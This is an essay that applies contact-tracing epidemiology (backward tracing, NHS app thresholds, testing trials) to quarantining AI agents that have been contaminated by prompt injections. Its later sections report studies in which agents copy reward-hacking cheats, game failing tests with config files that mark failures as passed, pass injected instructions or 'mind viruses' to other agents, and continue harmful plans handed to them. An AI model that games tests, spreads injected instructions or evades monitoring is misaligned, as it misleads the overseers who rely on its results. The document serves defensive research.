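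Quarantining a healthy agent by mistake can therefore protect it, by keeping it away from contaminated files and messages until someone has cleaned them up. For the same reason, releasing an agent that tests clean is safe only if its surroundings are also clean. The surroundings of OpenAI's agents were not clean on July 19, when the agents found leftover keys. If the operator knows which file is contaminated, removing that file protects the agents equally well without stopping them.

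The two-ring policy also quarantined fewer people, as few as 6% at the peak, when the simulated residents stopped meeting anyone they had seen on only one of the three days. Similarly, agents that can read only the files they need would have fewer contacts, so a wide quarantine would include fewer of them. Haslemere is one small network, and the data leave out children under 13, so the percentages may not carry over to a city. But wherever people have many contacts, a second ring soon includes much of the population.

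### Tracing back to a common source

The methods described so far mostly trace forward, from a patient to the people they may have infected. Backward tracing looks for the person or event that infected the patient, then for everyone else infected there. In South Korea, tracing backward from Patient 31 led to a church gathering. *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2020) reports that this event eventually caused more than 5,000 cases, over half the country's total at the time.

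Backward tracing tends to find large sources because they have more victims who can lead back to them. Suppose ten people have spread a disease, nine of them to one person each and the tenth to 11 people. A tracer who picks one of the 20 victims at random and works backwards has an 11 in 20 chance, or 55%, of reaching the tenth spreader, and from there can find the ten other people that spreader infected.

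Kojaku and colleagues express this in terms of *k*, a person's number of contacts. Someone with twice as many contacts is about twice as likely to catch the disease and can then pass it to about twice as many people, so the chance of turning up as a source is roughly proportional to *k*². Tracers can use this without knowing who infected whom, by listing the contacts of many patients and starting with the names that appear most often.

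In Kojaku and colleagues' simulations, tracing of this kind prevented about 20 infections for every person isolated. *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing* (Juul and Strogatz, 2022) showed that this estimate was roughly ten times too high. Kojaku and colleagues had simulated a whole epidemic first, then removed an isolated person along with everyone infected through that person. But many of those people had other infected contacts and would have caught the disease anyway. When Juul and Strogatz simulated the epidemic and the tracing together, each isolation prevented one or two infections. An operator who credits a quarantine with protecting every descendant of the isolated agent would make the same mistake, because some of those descendants may have read the same injection elsewhere.

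Juul and Strogatz also found that backward tracing prevented more infections per isolation than forward tracing when patients stayed equally infectious throughout their illness. Forward tracing did better when people were most infectious around the time symptoms started, as with COVID-19. By the time tracers reach a source, that person may already have infected most of the people they will infect. Forward tracing also did better when contacts were spread fairly evenly across the population, which left few large spreaders to find.

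Results from real tracing programmes are mixed. *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19* describes a programme that asked patients about the seven days before their symptoms or test instead of the usual two. It found an additional 42% of cases, but backward tracing reached people 1.8 days later in their infection on average. A pilot in Rotterdam found no benefit, but Fraser, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Letter to the editor* that it took place during an almost total lockdown, when there were few gatherings to discover, and that the authorities already knew about more than half of the sources that patients named.

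Backward tracing suits agents well, because a few shared files may have hundreds of readers while most messages have one. If three agents make the same strange request, the operator can list everything each of them has read and look first at whatever appears on all three lists. In OpenAI's case, this would probably have led to the message board. Agents can pass on an injection within minutes, so an operator should isolate the known agents' descendants immediately, while looking for the common source. It should then extend the quarantine to the source's other readers, which may have had the injection longest.

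## COVID-19 in England: risk thresholds and testing in place of isolation

Vietnam treated everyone in the same ring alike, so an F1 went to a quarantine centre whether they had lived with a patient or only worked near one. In England and Wales, the NHS COVID-19 app estimated the risk of each meeting and told people to isolate only if that risk was above a threshold. Many users later reported test results through the app, which let researchers compare the threshold with actual infections.

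### How the app scored a meeting

Phones running the app exchanged Bluetooth signals and used the signal strength to estimate how far apart they were. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, other users' phones checked whether they had been near that person. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, explain that the app divided each encounter into windows of up to 30 minutes and gave each window a score:

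risk score = proximity × duration × infectiousness

The proximity value is constant within one metre and then falls with the square of the distance, so moving from one metre to two cuts the score to a quarter. Infectiousness depends on how many days separated the meeting from the start of the patient's symptoms, and counts as zero, standard or high (2.5 times standard). Ferretti and colleagues scale the result so that the usual cut-off for human contact tracers, 15 minutes at two metres, scores 1 if the patient has standard infectiousness. The app notified anyone with at least one window scoring above 1.11.

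| Meeting | Proximity | Duration | Infectiousness | Score | Notified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes at 2 metres | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 5 minutes within 1 metre | 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 30 minutes at 3 metres | 0.44 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 | No |
| 30 minutes at 3 metres, high infectiousness | 0.44 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.22 | Yes |

The app judged each window separately, so it would never notify someone who spent eight hours three metres from a patient of standard infectiousness. Each of that person's 16 windows would score 0.89, which is below the threshold, although the scores add up to about 14. Ferretti and colleagues found that each point of score added about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of catching the virus and reporting it. If this also holds below the threshold, where they had no data, that person's chance was about 4%, ten times that of someone who spent five minutes within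 a metre, whom the app would have notified. Similarly, an operator who checks each file against a threshold separately could overlook an agent that has read many slightly suspicious files.

### Infection risk by length and kind of contact

Ferretti and colleagues analysed 7 million contacts whom the app notified between April 2021 and February 2022. About 240,000 of them, or 3.4%, reported a positive test soon afterwards. The true share infected was higher, since some people never took a test or never reported the result.

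The chance that a contact led to a reported infection rose by about 1.1 percentage points per hour over the first few hours of exposure, then more slowly, and was still rising after several days. Among the people notified, the median contact lasted 40 minutes, while the median contact that led to an infection lasted six hours.

| Kind of contact | Share of contacts | Share of infections | Risk compared with the average contact |
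|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 hours in one day (mostly households) | 6% | 41% | 6.8 times |
| Shorter meetings on several days | 14% | 24% | 1.7 times |
| One shorter meeting | 80% | 35% | 0.4 times |

By these figures, a household contact was about 16 times as likely to catch the virus as someone who had one shorter meeting. People who live with a patient may be more likely to take a test, which would exaggerate the difference. The app did not record ventilation or vaccination, so each figure is an average over very different situations.

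Even with good measurements, it was hard to tell which contacts had caught the virus. Using the length of exposure and the local infection rate, Ferretti and colleagues ranked an infected contact above an uninfected one in 73% of pairs. Machine learning with more detailed data did hardly any better.

### Moving the threshold

Risk rose steadily with the score, so there was no natural threshold. Under the break-even rule, the right threshold depends on C/H.

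A threshold of one hour would still have caught 82% of the infections the app traced. More than half of all contacts were shorter than that, so at least 3.5 million people would not have been notified. The other 18% of infections were at most 43,000 reported cases. The app therefore notified at least 80 people with short exposures for each reported infection among them, or at least 27 to 40 if true infections were two to three times the reported number. An official who thought that one infected person not isolating did 20 times as much harm as one needless isolation should have raised the threshold, but one who put the ratio at 200 would have had good reason to keep it as it was.

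The data cannot show what a lower threshold would have done, because the app sent researchers nothing about people below it. An earlier update, on October 29, 2020, gives some idea. It lowered the threshold, and the app began to send 2.9 times as many notifications per case. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the app's estimated effect on cases rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Each extra notification therefore prevented about 75% to 95% as many cases as an earlier one, which suggests that the first threshold had left out many people worth warning. Some of the increase may come from the method, since one way of estimating the effect starts by counting notifications.

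Ferretti and colleagues modelled a second threshold, an "amber" notification under which people with medium-length exposures take a test instead of isolating. In their example, this reduced the social and economic burden by 30% to 50% while preventing about as much infection as a single threshold.

Governments adopted the two-metre, 15-minute rule on little evidence, and the analysis of the app's data appeared only in December 2023, long after England had stopped routine contact tracing. Operators of AI agents could learn much faster by recording how each quarantined agent was exposed and what inspection later found, then adjusting the threshold after every incident.

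### How many cases the app prevented

Wymant and colleagues (2021) made the first national estimate of the app's effect, covering its first three months. Their model multiplied the number of notifications by the share of notified people who were infected, the fraction of their infectious period that remained, the reduction in their risky contacts, and the number of later cases each infection would have caused. They also made a separate estimate by comparing areas where many people used the app with areas where few did.

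*Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021) reports two estimates of how many cases the app prevented. The model gave 284,000, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000, and the comparison of areas gave 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. There were 1.9 million recorded cases in the same period, so the app prevented about 13% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred by the first estimate, and about 24% by the second.

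The estimates may differ for at least two reasons. People in areas with many users may have been more cautious anyway, which would make the second estimate too high. The first may be too low because it excludes indirect benefits. For example, some users may have met fewer people to avoid being told to isolate.

Using a version of the model, Kendall and colleagues estimated that the app prevented about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths in its first year. It sent 7 million notifications in that time, or about seven for each case prevented (five to 16 over the full range). Hsieh and colleagues estimated that Taiwan's SARS quarantine prevented one case for every 109 contacts. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because COVID-19 was far more widespread and the English estimate includes long chains of later infections. The English estimate also relies on the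 assumption that notified people cut their risky contacts by 60% on average before the Delta variant and by 40% afterwards.

### The summer of 2021

In spring 2021, many venues in England began to require visitors to check in, and the app was a convenient way to do it. Active users rose to 18 million by early July, as restrictions eased and Delta spread. At the peak, the app and human tracers together sent more than 1.5 million requests to isolate a week. Newspapers called it the "pingdemic". Employers complained of staff shortages, and the government let some workers in critical jobs, such as food distribution, take daily tests instead of isolating.

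Notifications had also become less informative. In May, when the virus was rare, the odds of testing positive were 77 times as high for users with a recent notification as for other users. This ratio later fell as low as 2.4. Kendall and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the rise in cases, because people without a notification had also become more likely to have the virus. An operator would likewise learn little from an agent's exposure to a compromised one if most of the operator's agents were already contaminated by other routes.

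The government made two changes in August. The first shortened the period for which the app traced contacts of people who tested positive without symptoms, from five days to two. *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact* explains that the app counted this period back from the date of the test. The change reduced the number of notifications, but people who had met the patient earlier no longer received a warning. Then, from August 16, contacts who had been fully vaccinated or were aged 16 to 18 were advised to take a test and no longer had to isolate.

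The number of phones with the app's contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. The app could trace a meeting only if both people were using it, so if users were spread evenly, this 24% fall would have reduced the number of traceable meetings by about 42%. Kendall and colleagues think the many notifications and the bad publicity may have caused the decline, and that some people may have deleted the app after a notification, but they had no data to confirm either. People may also have had less reason to keep the app as restrictions eased.

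Evidence on whether people obeyed the notifications is poor. Kendall and colleagues mention official surveys that found fairly high compliance, but the samples were small. *Feasibility and acceptability of daily testing at school* cites evidence that compliance outside schools may be as low as 11% among contacts without symptoms. Only 40% to 55% of app users who tested positive agreed to let the app warn their contacts.

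These refusals do different amounts of damage. Someone who ignores a request to isolate prevents no infections but also avoids the burden of isolating, so the balance of harm and burden for everyone else stays much the same. Someone who deletes the app or withholds a result removes a whole set of contacts from the record, so those contacts can't be asked to isolate, whatever the threshold. AI agents can't delete the software that monitors them if it is well protected, but the staff who run them might move urgent work to an unmonitored system if false quarantines keep interrupting it. An operator should count that loss of monitoring as part of C.

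The mass isolation may still have done some good. Cases fell steeply right after notifications peaked, and some researchers have suggested that the notifications helped cause the fall. Kendall and colleagues did not test this.

### The healthy contacts that models leave out

Many epidemic models would understate the burden of quarantine in a summer like this one, because they use "exposed" to mean someone who has caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. A simulated quarantine of exposed people therefore contains no healthy ones. In *A model with exposure in the epidemiological sense Part 1*, Hameni Nkwayep, Arino and Tchepmo Djomegni (2026) built a model in which some exposed people become infected and the rest return to the healthy population.

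When the chance of infection was low, up to ten times as many people were exposed in their model as were in the early stage of infection in a standard model. The time healthy people would spend in isolation was negligible while the disease was dying out, but it rose sharply as soon as the disease could sustain an epidemic. A standard model would therefore overestimate how many cases each day of isolation prevents.

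Hameni Nkwayep and colleagues did not fit their model to a real outbreak, and they use time spent in the exposed group as a stand-in for time in isolation. Real quarantines can be much less efficient than their figure of ten suggests. In English secondary schools in 2021, only about 2% of schools' identified contacts had the virus, or about 50 contacts for each infected one. A simulation of quarantine for AI agents should include those that were exposed but clean, because without them the widest quarantine will always look best.

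### Two trials of testing in place of isolation

Two randomised trials in England examined whether contacts could take daily tests instead of staying at home. They used lateral flow tests, which give a result within minutes but miss some infections that a laboratory PCR test would find. Both were non-inferiority trials, designed to show that the new policy was not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin.

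*A cluster-randomised trial of the impact of a policy of daily testing* (Young, Eyre and colleagues) assigned 201 secondary schools and colleges to one of two policies between April and June 2021. In 99 of them, contacts of a case at the school isolated for ten days. In the other 102, contacts could take a test each school day for a week and attend if it was negative, but they still had to isolate outside school. Pupils who lived with an infected person could not take part.

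| Outcome | Isolation | Daily testing |
|---|---|---|
| Infections with symptoms, per 100,000 people per week | 59.1 | 61.8 |
| Contacts without symptoms who tested positive by PCR | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Contacts who developed symptoms and tested positive | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| School days that pupils missed because of COVID-19 | 1.8% | 1.5% |

After adjusting for local infection rates and other differences, Young and colleagues estimated that the daily-testing schools had 4% fewer symptomatic infections, with a plausible range from 25% fewer to 22% more. Even the top of that range was well below the 50% increase they had set as their limit. The daily-testing schools also had fewer absences, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance, partly because only 42% of eligible contacts took part in the testing.

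Jon Deeks, a biostatistician at the University of Birmingham, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint from trial looking at daily testing* that many people would find an increase much smaller than 50% unacceptable. Young and colleagues had chosen the margin by assuming that 20% of contacts would be infected and that up to 30% would be tolerable. The actual share was about 2%, so a 50% increase would have meant one more infection per 100 contacts. This makes the margin easier to defend for a school with few cases, but the trial provides little evidence about what would happen when the virus is common.

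In the same collection, Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, pointed out the more basic problem that the trial had no comparison group of schools that did nothing about contacts. The two policies could therefore have done equally well because both worked or because neither did.

Love, Ready and colleagues (2022), in *Daily use of lateral flow devices by contacts of confirmed COVID-19 cases*, ran a larger trial among adults from April to July 2021. After withdrawals, 23,500 people were assigned to isolate for ten days and 26,123 to take seven daily tests, with permission to go out for 24 hours after each negative result. About 10.1% of the isolation group and 8.9% of the testing group caught the virus. The main outcome was the share of infected participants' own contacts who then became cases, which after adjustment was 7.5% for the isolation group and 6.3%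 for the testing group. The difference of 1.2 percentage points in favour of testing had a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.3 points. The trial's threshold for accepting testing was a result no more than 1.9 points worse than isolation.

It would be surprising if letting people out reduced infections, and there are other possible explanations in the trial's design. *Study‐design in pandemics* reports that people were assigned to groups by whether they registered in the first or second half of a minute. Later members of a household could know which group they would join before they agreed to take part. The testing group was also told to make only essential trips and avoid visiting people indoors, so the trial compared isolation with testing plus caution. People who were supposed to isolate may also have often gone out.

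The review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* rated the overall evidence for testing contacts instead of isolating them as moderate. Both trials supported this approach, but one modelling study concluded that it could not contain outbreaks.

### What a release test must do

A negative result on a release test has to make the chance of infection low enough that isolation is no longer worthwhile. How much it lowers that chance depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of infected people the test detects.

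In the school trial, the lateral flow test detected 32 of 60 infections that PCR had found, a sensitivity of 53%. Among 1,000 contacts of whom 2% are infected, it would find about 11 of the 20 infected people and miss 9. Those 9 would go back to class with about 980 healthy pupils, so slightly under 1% of the people released would be infected. In general, if *p* is the share infected before the test and *s* is the sensitivity, the share infected among those who test negative is

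*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

This ignores false alarms, which were rare in the trial (2 in 3,166 tests). Under the break-even rule, the operator should release people if the result is below C/H. The table uses a C/H of 1% and three measured sensitivities. The lowest comes from mass testing in Liverpool, which *Study‐design in pandemics* describes. The highest comes from an earlier study of daily testing by Love and Ready.

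| Share of contacts infected | Missed per 1,000 at 40% sensitivity | Missed at 53% | Missed at 83% | Sensitivity needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 9 | 3 | 51% |
| 10% | 60 | 47 | 17 | 91% |
| 30% | 180 | 141 | 51 | 98% |

The school test was just good enough for contacts with a 2% risk, but would have been far too weak for people with a 30% risk. An operator may therefore be able to release a distant descendant after a quick check, while a direct child of the compromised ancestor needs a much better one.

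By this arithmetic, one negative result should not have been enough to release the adults in Love and colleagues' trial, because nearly 10% of them were infected. But each result released them for only a day, and then they tested again. If every test had an independent 53% chance of detecting an infection, five tests would miss about 2% of infected people. In practice, errors are not independent, because a person with little virus may test negative several days in a row. However, someone in the first days of an infection will often test positive later, as the amount of virus rises.

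Lateral flow tests are also better at finding people with a lot of virus, who tend to be the most infectious. The infections they miss may therefore lead to fewer later cases, on average, than the ones they find. Deeks doubted that this was very reassuring for schools, because contacts who test negative may be early in an infection and about to become infectious.

Poor compliance with isolation also strengthens the case for using even a weak test instead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contacts are infected and everyone who tests positive stays at home. A single test with 53% sensitivity leaves 9 infected people at large. Asking all contacts to isolate leaves 8 at large if 60% comply, but 18 if only 11% do. Testing leaves fewer infected people at large whenever the test's sensitivity is higher than the compliance rate.

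This is a reason not to apply the trials' results directly to AI agents. An operator can enforce quarantine almost completely by revoking an agent's credentials and stopping its process, so a release test has to be much more sensitive to match quarantine. Repeating a test may also add less than it does for a virus, because an agent's dormant instruction does not grow stronger each day, and a model that recognises tests may pass the same one every time. Daily testing could still be useful as a form of restricted release. For example, an exposed agent could work on tasks with reversible effects, with a check on each batch before anything leaves the system.

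### Ranking contacts by probability

The app used only a person's own meetings with confirmed cases. It ignored negative test results and contacts who had been exposed but not yet tested. Baker, Biazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemic mitigation by statistical inference from contact tracing data*, proposed using all of this information. In their scheme, each phone estimates its owner's chance of infection from any test results and symptoms, and from messages about risk sent by phones that have been near it. It then sends an update to those phones. Health authorities test the people with the highest estimates first.

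The same method could rank agents. Suppose a contaminated agent has a 30% chance of contaminating any agent that reads its output. Agent A has read the output of two agents known to be contaminated. Agent B has read the output of one, and also of four untested agents that each have a 90% chance of contamination because they opened the poisoned file. A count of confirmed contacts puts A first. But A's chance of contamination is 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 51%, while B's is

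1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.3)<sup>4</sup> = 80%.

If the four untested agents all turn out to be clean, B's chance drops to 30% and A moves to the top.

Baker and colleagues simulated outbreaks in a population of 500,000, starting with 50 infected people and letting the virus spread for ten days. They then compared four ways of choosing whom to test each day: at random, by number of contacts with confirmed cases, and by two versions of their risk estimate. When a positive test put the whole household in quarantine, the more accurate version stopped the epidemic after about 75 days with 1,000 tests a day. Counting contacts did much worse with the same number of tests. With 2,500 tests a day, the more accurate version still stopped the epidemic when tests missed 31% of infections, but counting contacts failed to control it once tests missed more than about 19%.

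The method worked in simulation without an exact model of the disease. Baker and colleagues calculated risk with a model that had only healthy, infected and recovered people, while the simulated epidemic also included age groups, workplaces and people without symptoms. They had no real contact data to test the method on, and the results depend heavily on how many people take part. With 60% of the population using the app, the method slowed the epidemic and lowered its peak but did not stop it. In England and Wales, the share of people over 16 with contact tracing switched on never rose above 29%.

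An operator that runs all its agents on one platform can come much closer to full participation. It would still need a rough transmission rate for each way one agent can influence another. Baker and colleagues could take their rates from population averages for a disease that many other researchers had already measured.

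## Agents that copy one another: measuring spread

An operator needs a transmission rate to rank agents by risk or to apply the break-even rule. Published rates for AI agents range from zero to nearly 100%. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, credit *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) with first showing that a malicious prompt can copy itself from agent to agent. In Paul and Nandy's own tests on models from 2024, 31% of attempts to pass instructions from one agent to another succeeded. The rate fell to 2.8% when every message carried a signature and a record of its origin.

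These tests show that contamination can spread, but they don't compare exposed agents with similar unexposed ones. The largest study to make that comparison appeared in November 2026.

### A test that honest code could not pass

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer. An agent could submit correct code and fail that test, report the test as faulty, or write code that produced the wrong answer. The instructions forbade the last option, a form of cheating that researchers call reward hacking.

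The study had 17 experiments, and Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each before running it. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, a total that counts an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of these agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because one test was faulty, only agents that cheated could get an "accepted" label.

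Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of exposure. The teams produced their own cheats, and a problem that tempted one agent to cheat probably tempted its teammates too. The same difficulty affects the share of message-board users who joined the attack on Hugging Face. Vaid's team instructions also included a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents had no teammates' work to read, 30 of 68 cheated with that statement in their instructions, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

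A later experiment avoids both problems by fixing the number of accepted cheats in the file.

| Model | No cheats shown | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing one cheat produced most of the effect, which is a reason to isolate an agent before it has seen several. But Luna's 96% cheating rate among exposed agents includes many that would have cheated anyway. If 44% of unexposed agents cheat, isolating only the exposed ones would leave much of the cheating in place. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied the cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time.

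### Rejected cheats, warnings and new tasks

An operator who catches a cheat might mark it as rejected and leave it in the file. Vaid tested this with an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, 59 (34%) cheated too. Another experiment added a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, which cut copying from 96% to 68%. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code fails. Vaid did not test deleting the cheat, the natural next step once an operator has saved a copy as evidence.

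Warnings worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned its team about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat. In a test with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. A warning takes few resources and doesn't stop anyone's work, so an operator can send it to agents well outside the quarantine.

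The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem, even though no teammates' work was available, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. For this kind of cheat, clearing an agent's context may therefore remove most of the contamination. Clearing the context would be less safe if an injection had told the agent to save instructions in its notes.

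### Isolating only the neighbours

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code, leaving 191 free to choose. No submission carried an "accepted" label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

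Isolating a cheater's neighbours might be enough if the operator knew every cheater and acted immediately. But in networks without warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30%, or about 57 agents per network, three rounds later. Isolating the planted cheater's six neighbours at that point would have caught at most six of those agents.

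The operator could instead isolate the neighbours of all 57 cheaters. If the 44% and 2% rates held in that round, about two-thirds of the network had a cheating neighbour. The quarantine would then cover about 127 agents and catch 56 of the 57 cheaters, so more than half of the quarantined agents would not be cheaters.

Even in the first round, when 11% of agents (about 21 per network) cheated, at least 15 of the 21 had probably started without seeing a cheat, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Vaid looked for the reason in a separate experiment, in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and none did when the file was empty. Even a perfect lineage record would not lead to agents like these, because they do not descend from the planted cheater, so an operator also has to check agents that face the same impossible task.

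On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. The transmission rate was therefore high on one task and apparently zero on another, even though the model and the kind of network were the same.

### Other models and other cheats

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found an equally wide range across models. They trained small open-weight models until they cheated on coding tests, then showed 14 clean models examples of the cheaters' code from other tasks. One of the cheaters mostly added a configuration file that made failed tests show as passed. Given ten examples from that model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

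The form of the cheat also mattered. Opus 4.7's rate fell to 19% when the examples came from a source that mostly cheated by ending the test early. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because a command to stop looks out of place, while the configuration file looks like part of an ordinary test setup.

A low rate on the first attempt can also be misleading. When GPT-5.5 failed a task and retried it after seeing the error messages, it cheated on about 25% of those tasks. Tests of whether a model copies contamination should therefore include tasks that the model fails at first.

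Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common as agents learn from one another's passing code. Let *k* be the number of examples each agent sees, *θ* the chance that it copies the cheat when exactly one example contains it, and *u* its chance of passing when none does. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing code multiplies at each step by about

R = *kθ* / *u*.

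Suppose an agent sees five examples and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. R is 0.63 on an easy task that the agent passes 80% of the time, so the cheat dies out. R rises to 2.5 on a hard task that the agent passes 20% of the time, and the cheat spreads because there is too little honest passing code to dilute it. Most tasks discussed on OpenAI's message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so conditions there favoured spread.

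In some of the experiments on hard tasks, cheating increased down a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the original source had left, and the comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and persuasive. The break-even illustration assumes the same transmission rate in every generation, but in a chain like this, later generations could be more contagious than the ancestor.

### An epidemic model with two missing numbers

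Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapted a standard disease model to agents. At any moment, an agent's session is in one of four states:

- Susceptible: it has a clean context.
- Exposed: it has received an unsafe plan but has not acted on it.
- Infected: it acts on the plan and can pass it on.
- Recovered: it has corrected itself, or someone has quarantined or reset it.

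Recovery does not make a session immune, and a reset session can become susceptible again. Four parameters control the movement between states.

| Parameter | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a clean session goes wrong by itself at one decision | Rough indication: harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks |
| *q* | Chance that an exposed session adopts the plan | Partly measured: harmful actions in 40% to 95% of tests |
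| *λ* | Rate at which an infected session passes its state to others | Not measured |
| *γ* | Rate at which infected sessions recover or someone contains them | Not measured |

When all agents are alike, each infected session infects R<sub>0</sub> = *λq*/*γ* others on average, and an outbreak can grow if R<sub>0</sub> is above 1. Suppose an infected session hands work to four others an hour. If containing it takes 15 minutes on average, it hands work to one other session, so R<sub>0</sub> equals *q*, which is between 0.4 and 0.95, and the outbreak shrinks. If containing it takes an hour, R<sub>0</sub> is between 1.6 and 3.8, and the outbreak can grow. In this example, the speed of containment determines whether the outbreak can grow, even though *q* is very uncertain.

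To estimate *q*, Wu and colleagues had a model with weakened safeguards start a harmful job and stop just before the harmful step. They then gave this history to another model and told it to continue. Four model setups carried out the harm in 40%, 55%, 85% and 95% of cases. Each setup complied less often when the researchers asked for the same harm directly, with rates from 10% to 90%.

Each figure comes from 20 scenarios, each run once. With so few runs, even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The experiment also stopped after one handover, so it did not show an outbreak.

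Other epidemic models rely on assumptions where measurements are missing. *AgentWorm* (2026) multiplies a measured success rate of 84% by an assumed five contacts per cycle to get 4.2 new infections. With one contact per cycle, the same success rate would give 0.84.

An experiment's design can also determine the adoption rate it measures. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false claim among six agents running Grok 4.3. Exactly a third of the exposed agents adopted it, whether each agent had two, four or five neighbours. But the researchers had told the agents that the false report was 80% reliable and that their own information was between 74% and 90% reliable. Two of the six possible values for their own information were below 80%, and the model followed the stated figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment confirms that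 more links expose more agents, but Niu and colleagues acknowledge that it tests whether a model follows instructions, not how readily it picks up errors naturally.

### How ordinary errors cascade

Errors can spread among agents even when there is no attacker and the agents have no reason to cheat. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions in each of six popular agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, including in some teams that had a reviewer.

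They then fitted a spread model to four team layouts. In each round, a contaminated agent had a 37% to 92% chance of passing the error to a given reader. At most 2.5% of contaminated agents recovered per round, so waiting for a team to correct itself would achieve very little.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a coordinator directs the other agents, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. In LangChain, a bare false claim corrupted the final result in at most 3% of runs, but the same kind of claim presented as company policy did so in 85% to 97%. Like Vaid's "accepted" label, this suggests that apparent approval can matter more than content.

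*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations in which personal assistants read one another's files but never exchanged messages. In networks of 30 assistants, each assistant contaminated early on passed the contamination to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. But 53% of all contaminated assistants contaminated nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. One file was still contaminating new readers 41 steps after an assistant wrote it.

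In smaller networks, assistants that read a contaminated file adopted its content in 69% to 100% of cases, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were contaminated. Limited contact with contaminated files did more to contain the spread than resistance to their content, so withdrawing a few widely read files could prevent much of the spread while leaving most assistants running.

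### Where the comparison with disease fails

Resetting an agent is much faster than curing a patient, but the next file the agent reads can contaminate it again. In the file-sharing simulations, one line of contamination stalled for 23 steps and then resumed because its files were still in circulation.

Contamination can also increase without any contact between agents when an operator copies a contaminated one. If an operator starts 100 agents from a saved state that contains an injection, all 100 start with it in their context. A transmission rate measured between separate agents does not apply to these copies.

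Contamination can change form more freely than a virus can. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on (*Mind Viruses*, 2026). In one chain, a message promoting American dominance became, several agents later, a statement that the agents' existence depended on the stability of the Linux infrastructure they ran on. Some ideas spread just as well after losing their original content, so a test that looks for the original message would miss agents that are still contagious. They also found that a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune, and that some warned agents persuaded contaminated ones to remove the idea.

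Agents that run the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, whereas people differ in their immunity. Suppose half of all models never copy a certain cheat and the other half copy it 94% of the time. If each agent in a chain runs a model chosen at random, the cheat reaches the fifth generation with probability 0.47<sup>5</sup>, or about 2%. If all the agents run one model and the operator doesn't know whether it copies the cheat, the probability is half of 0.94<sup>5</sup>, or about 37%. The average transmission rate is 47% in both cases, but the operator needs a much wider quarantine when all the agents run one model.

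### The break-even rule from 2% to 94%

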